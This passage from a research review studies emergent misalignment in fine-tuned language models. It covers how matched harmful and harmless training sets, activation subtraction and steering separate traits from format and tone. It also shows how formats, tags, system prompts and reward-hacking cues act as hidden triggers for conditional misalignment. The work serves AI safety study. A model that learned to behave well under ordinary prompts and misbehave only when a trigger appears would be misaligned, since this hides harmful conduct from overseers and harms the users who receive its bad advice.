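| Gemma 3 27B | Jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona | 120, 87, 92 | 62.1% |
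| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 24, 30, 32 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Villainous declarations of power | 74, 174, 330 | 35.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 4, 4, 5 | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The end justifies the means | 645, 107, 1430 | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 241, 5, 48 | 10.4% |

In each model, the feature with the stronger effect ranked lower in every domain. A researcher who examined only the top 50 features would have found the sarcasm features but missed the villain features. The harmful training answers were meant to be subtle, and a filter had removed the overtly harmful ones, but the sarcasm features' high ranks could still reflect a leftover difference in tone. Alternatively, the models may associate sarcasm with the kind of character they have learned to imitate. Subtracting the aligned model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

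To check that steering itself wasn't causing misalignment, Vetter and colleagues used the randomly picked features mentioned earlier as a baseline.

| Model | Random features from the top 200 | Features chosen for their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20% | 3.28% |

The figures are the average share of misaligned answers at each feature's best steering strength, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The random features are a demanding baseline because they had also shifted strongly. The comparison shows that a large shift left after the subtraction usually isn't enough to cause misalignment. It slightly favours the chosen features, since the researchers tried extra steering strengths on the promising ones, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Even among the chosen features, only about one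 in five induced misalignment.

### Using harmless prompts instead of a harmless model

A researcher who can't train a twin can subtract the shift on a second set of prompts. Nakamura compared three chat assistants with their pretrained versions on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, and computed

shift on harmful requests − average shift on harmless questions

Subtracting the activation shift on harmless questions from the shift on harmful ones is called a difference-in-differences. Nakamura wanted to recover the refusal direction, which earlier work had defined as an assistant's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Even when both models received the same chat markers, the main direction of the shift had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, because a large part of the shift was common to all prompts. Subtracting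 the shift on harmless questions raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

Some of this improvement is built into the arithmetic. On average, the subtraction equals

(assistant on harmful − assistant on harmless) − (pretrained on harmful − pretrained on harmless)

and the first bracket is the refusal direction itself. The result shows that the method removes a shift common to all prompts, but it is less impressive as independent evidence that the method finds the right trait.

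The method also suits refusal better than emergent misalignment. Refusal should appear on harmful requests and not on factual questions, whereas a broad disposition may be present on both. If the invented model shifted by (8, 4, 1) on questions that invite misalignment and by (8, 4, 0.8) on neutral ones, subtracting the second from the first would leave (0, 0, 0.2). This would cancel topic and format but also most of the trait, which a comparison with a twin would preserve.

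### How to build and check matched pairs

The following procedure combines practices from these studies with ordinary experimental controls. The numerical limits are reasonable starting points and not established standards.

1. **Write each pair from one draft.** Have a language model write a good answer, then change only what makes it harmful, such as the dose, the recommendation or the vulnerable line of code. Keep the opening, the order of points and the layout. Writing the two answers from separate instructions makes it easier for their tone to diverge, and many of Wang and colleagues' obviously wrong answers were cartoonish.

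2. **Specify the tone of both answers.** They should be equally confident, formal and warm, and neither should contain jokes or sarcasm. If the good answers contain warnings, the harmful ones need sentences of similar length in the same places.

3. **Match length within each pair.** A difference of up to 10% in tokens is a sensible limit. Rewrite or discard whole pairs, because removing single answers would leave the two models with different prompts. Equal averages are not enough if one set mixes very short answers with very long ones.

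4. **Try to tell the sets apart by their surface.** Train a simple classifier on length, punctuation, headings, lists, the share of code and common words such as "the" and "but". Exclude words that carry the content, since these differ by design. On pairs the classifier has not seen, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. Suppose harmful answers average 90 words and good ones 130, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30. Length alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.83. With averages of 110 and 113, it would be about 0.53.

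5. **Check the tone separately.** Show graders both answers in random order and ask which is blunter, then which is more sarcastic. Each set should win about half the time. The graders can see which answer is harmful, which may bias them, so it also helps to have the original model read both sets and to compare its activations along directions for formality or sarcasm.

6. **Train more than one twin.** Use the same recipe, order of examples and number of steps for the harmful model and its twin, and repeat the pair with at least three seeds. Then subtract the twins from one another. The size of those differences is the noise level that the difference between harmful and harmless models has to exceed.

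7. **Test the twin before subtracting it.** Confirm that it learned its training data and that its activations moved. Measure its misalignment on general questions and on questions close to its training subject, in both the training format and ordinary chat.

8. **Add a second twin if the tone still differs.** Rewrite the good answers in the tone of the harmful ones. In the invented example, this twin would shift by (8, 6, 0), and subtracting it from (8, 6, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1). With harmful answers in the original polite tone as well, the four datasets form a factorial design that can show whether tone and harm simply add.

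9. **Report every part of the subtraction, then steer.** Give the projections of the harmful model and the twin as well as their difference, all measured on the same text. Add the remaining direction to the original model and compare its effect with that of other directions of the same length, including differences between twins. If only the harmful remainder produces misaligned answers, it contains something that causes the trait, whatever else is still mixed in.

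## When is format or tone part of the disposition?

Matching or subtracting format and tone keeps researchers from mistaking them for a trait, but it can also remove part of a real trait. Suppose harmful training teaches a model to act like a mocking villain, and its bad advice comes partly from playing that character. A control model trained on good answers in the same mocking tone may pick up some of the character too, in which case subtracting its activations from the harmful model's also removes part of the trait.

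Statisticians call this over-control. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes it as controlling for a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. The estimate then leaves out the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. In an example from *DoWhy* (2021), a treatment has a true effect of 10, but an analyst who mistakes a mediator for a confounder gets an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but an experiment could, and researchers who fine-tune models can run one because they choose the training data.

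In the invented example with axes for topic, style and trait, the harmful model shifted by (8, 6, 1) and a harmless twin trained in the same mocking tone shifted by (8, 6, 0). Subtracting the twin's shift left (0, 0, 1). If the mocking tone itself brings out some of the trait, the twin shifts by (8, 6, 0.6) instead, and subtraction leaves only (0, 0, 0.4). You couldn't tell from this remainder alone that more than half of the trait is missing.

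### Three relations and how to tell them apart

Format or tone can accompany a trait, trigger it or make up part of it.

| Relation | Prediction | Effect of removing format or tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanies the trait | The harmful model misbehaves equally often with and without the format, and harmless training in that format causes no misbehaviour | Removes a confound |
| Triggers the trait | The harmful model misbehaves much more when the prompt contains the format, but a harmless model trained in that format does not | Hides the trait |
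| Partly constitutes the trait | Training on the tone alone produces some misaligned content, and suppressing the tone reduces such content even on neutral prompts | Removes part of the trait |

These tests need a grader that judges what an answer recommends, regardless of how rude it is. In the tone-only fine-tunes described earlier, training models to swear produced a few malicious answers, but training them to be cold did not make them less accurate. A property can also be related to a trait in more than one way. For example, after training on insecure code, a model may write code out of habit and also misbehave more when someone asks for code.

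### Format as a trigger

The clearest evidence of triggering comes from *Conditional misalignment*, in which Dubiński and colleagues asked their fish-recipe models matched pairs of questions. With 20% poisoned recipes in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and never to one bored on a road trip.

The trigger in that case is a subject, but a format can also be a trigger, as the Python template was for GPT-4o. Even when insecure code made up only a fifth of GPT-4.1's training data and the rest was harmless chat, the model gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time with the template and at most 2.1% of the time without it.

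A better-controlled test used the educational version of insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing a class and having a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of question, so the wrapper alone did not cause misalignment or mislead the grader. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The educational model is a common control for insecure code, but the GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers when the context resembled its training.

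Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the training error in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Mixing in harmless data reduces the general shift but can leave the context-specific tendencies, which would mostly not show up in activation differences averaged over neutral text.

Triggers don't have to match the training text closely. In one experiment, every insecure-code example came with a system prompt telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop a model from adopting the bad behaviour by default. The resulting GPT-4.1 models also misbehaved under harmless system prompts, including one that asked for a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did.

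Activations may help researchers find such prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in activation space predicted a trigger's strength better than text comparisons alone. Li and colleagues found a related pattern without inoculation. The closer a test prompt's activation in the original model was to the average for the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Triggering may therefore often be a matter of degree.

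Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model needs harmless examples to learn a trigger. He trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Each prompt included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and each answer had these tags.

| Model | Misaligned without the tag request | Misaligned with the tag request |
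|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Ordinary training on harmful medical advice produced 9.5 to 23.5% misaligned answers, so the tags controlled when the trait appeared without weakening it much. Removing the tag request as a formatting confound would have made all three models look aligned. The request separated aligned from misaligned behavior less cleanly for financial advice, where Qwen gave 16.25% misaligned answers without it and 40% with it. Two rewordings of the request produced rates of 10 to 11%, which Saxena takes as evidence that the models respond to its meaning. But both rewordings named the tags, so the tags themselves could be the trigger.

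Harmless examples were unnecessary there, but in other cases they can create a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on reward-hacking examples that all had the same unusual system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When these examples made up 20% of a dataset and the rest were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the unusual prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt did not change.

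Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression. If every example contains both the task and the cue, there is no way to tell from the data which one goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the cue, so a model can fit both sets only if its bad behaviour depends on the cue. Researchers who build matched harmful and harmless datasets should therefore train a separate model on each, because training one model on both could create the trigger they want to test for.

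### Transfer follows the task more than the topic

Some apparent differences in format are differences in the task a prompt sets. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned one model on misaligned answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12.

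Misalignment spread more readily to a new domain than to a new task. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would tend to misbehave more when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do.

Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a coherent but harmful answer, and a summary of a maths passage leaves little. This can't fully explain the result, because the misalignment rate was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. If only the prompt's room for harm mattered, the same test task would produce the most misalignment whatever task the model had trained on.

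Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of tasks and domains directly. Each prompt had two valid answers, and they labeled one of them misaligned. Changing the task sharply reduced transfer, even between similar domains. Neither experiment fully separates a task from its usual layout, since summaries and advice differ in layout as well as purpose.

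If every prompt asks for advice, testing a model on medicine, finance and sports may overstate how general its disposition is. Averaging over tasks or subtracting their effects can hide that the disposition is strong in some tasks and weak in others.

### Phrasing that helps misalignment spread

The form of the training answers can also affect whether a broad trait develops. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features known to cause misalignment when used for steering. Many of these were about villains, domination or manipulation. For three of the features, they turned the best matches into 1,000 training pairs in two ways. In one, they kept the human-written text as the answer and added a suitable question. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer based on the document. A third dataset contained synthetic pairs based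 on random documents.

| Training answers | Misaligned, Gemma 2 9B | Misaligned, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, selected documents | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic, selected documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic, random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

These results are for the highest learning rate. Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written villain texts do not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic pairs with the same content do. The random documents show that question-and-answer form and machine phrasing explain only part of the effect, since the selected content adds to it.

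The contrast between human and synthetic text is weaker than it appears in the table. Human-written text made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, and incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 8.6% are misaligned with human text and 7.5% with synthetic text. For Gemma 3 the gap remains, at 6.7% with human text and 11.5% with synthetic text. At the lowest learning rate, human text could leave the models mostly coherent, with under 1% of answers misaligned, but synthetic text also gave only about 2%. The experiment shows that relevant content isn't enough to produce a coherent misaligned assistant, but it does not separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of the machine-written phrasing.

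Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, made a smaller change to the text. They suspected that metaphors spread bad behaviour from one subject to another. "Bypass", for instance, can describe avoiding a medical precaution or a security control. They used a language model to find 49,772 metaphors in about 19,000 harmful medical answers, then masked them. Rewriting the metaphors as literal phrases instead could have changed the meaning or tone in other ways. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens.

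| Model and test subject | Misaligned, random masks | Misaligned, metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, law | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, law | 47.0% | 44.2% |

The random masks rule out missing words alone as the cause of the difference. But metaphors are often verbs and nouns that carry the point of a sentence, while many random tokens are words like "the", so masking equally informative literal words would be a fairer control. The effect was also small in the 8-billion-parameter model.

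Masking metaphors in good answers similarly weakened their effect on other subjects. When Hu and colleagues used ten good medical answers to repair a misaligned model, 24.5% of its answers on other subjects remained critically harmful with metaphors masked, compared with 16.5% with random masks. Metaphors therefore seem to help both good and bad training generalize across subjects. Removing them from the training data as mere style could make the resulting trait narrower, even though they are not part of a malicious character.

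### Tone as part of the character

Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that tone is part of misalignment. One of the sarcasm features that changed misalignment when steered activates most strongly on long passages that combine a sarcastic tone with harmful advice. References to a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona also appeared in some misaligned reasoning models' chains of thought.

Steering with the toxic-character feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. The sarcasm feature may change the content of an answer as well as its tone, or a grader may be counting irony as error, since sarcastic remarks are often literally false.

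*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives independent evidence that models connect manner with conduct. It trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories about helpful characters and dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type of character started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers swapped these habits in a second dataset. In ordinary chat, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this preference.

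Another set of stories featured a sarcastic character who used lists and ended replies in French. As the researchers added these properties to the system prompt, the assistant mostly showed more of that character's unrelated habit, so tone and format can both help select which character a model plays. This supports the link, but it doesn't show that sarcasm is itself a component of misalignment, because the habits were harmless and the character's manner works at least partly as a trigger.

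Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. After training on insecure code, models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. When the original models were instead told to be evil, the average was −0.08, and with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt it was +0.43. However, the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. A persona that appears mainly in familiar contexts would also produce the pattern found after fine-tuning, so the result only counts against a persona that is always present. Tone could still be part of a persona that appears in some contexts and not others.

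Misalignment often occurs without a distinctive style, which is a reason to subtract style. Subtly bad advice caused at least as much misalignment as cartoonish advice, and Nadaf's persona and style subspaces overlapped only modestly. Sarcasm is therefore not necessary for misalignment, but it may still be part of the character that some models learn. If it is, subtracting it from every model by default would understate the misaligned disposition in those models.

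### Why the interaction is safer to report

A factorial design avoids having to decide in advance whether format belongs to the trait. For triggering, suppose with invented numbers that a harmful model and its harmless twin give these readings along a trait direction:

| | Harmless twin | Harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Prose prompts | 1 | 2 |
| Code prompts | 3 | 9 |

Harmful training adds 1 in prose and 6 in code. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

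(9 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 5

If format only accompanied the trait, the harmful model's reading on code prompts would be 4 and the interaction would be zero. Testing only in prose would give an effect of 1 and miss most of the trait. Subtracting the harmful model's whole change from prose to code would also miss most of it, because that change of 7 includes the trigger's effect. Comparing the models within each format removes the 2 units that code adds to the harmless twin and keeps the rest. The educational-code experiment has the same structure, with an interaction of about 7 percentage points in GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers.

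To test whether tone is part of the trait, researchers have to use the four datasets described earlier to vary the tone of the training data, not the prompts. The most important result comes from the model trained on good but mocking answers. If its trait reading rises and it also starts recommending harmful things, at least some of the rise belongs to the trait. If the reading rises but the model only becomes mocking, the rise is a confound.

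If all four readings are equally noisy, the interaction has a standard error √2 times that of the effect within one format, so estimating it as precisely takes twice as many training runs. The interaction also depends on whether changes are measured as differences or ratios. If harmful training raises misaligned answers from 1% to 2% in prose and from 10% to 20% in code, the interaction is 9 percentage points, but the rate doubles in both formats. Reporting all four readings lets others make either comparison.

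A measurement corrected for framing can miss a real difference between models. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught a model 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset had it assert the false fact on instruction, while the other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers also ran the datasets through the original model, projected the activations onto eight persona directions and subtracted the projections for a true version with the same framing. The results were similar for both datasets, so this measurement did not show that one was more harmful. The subtraction may have removed the relevant signal, or the persona directions may never have contained it. Comparing the projections before subtraction would help to distinguish these explanations.
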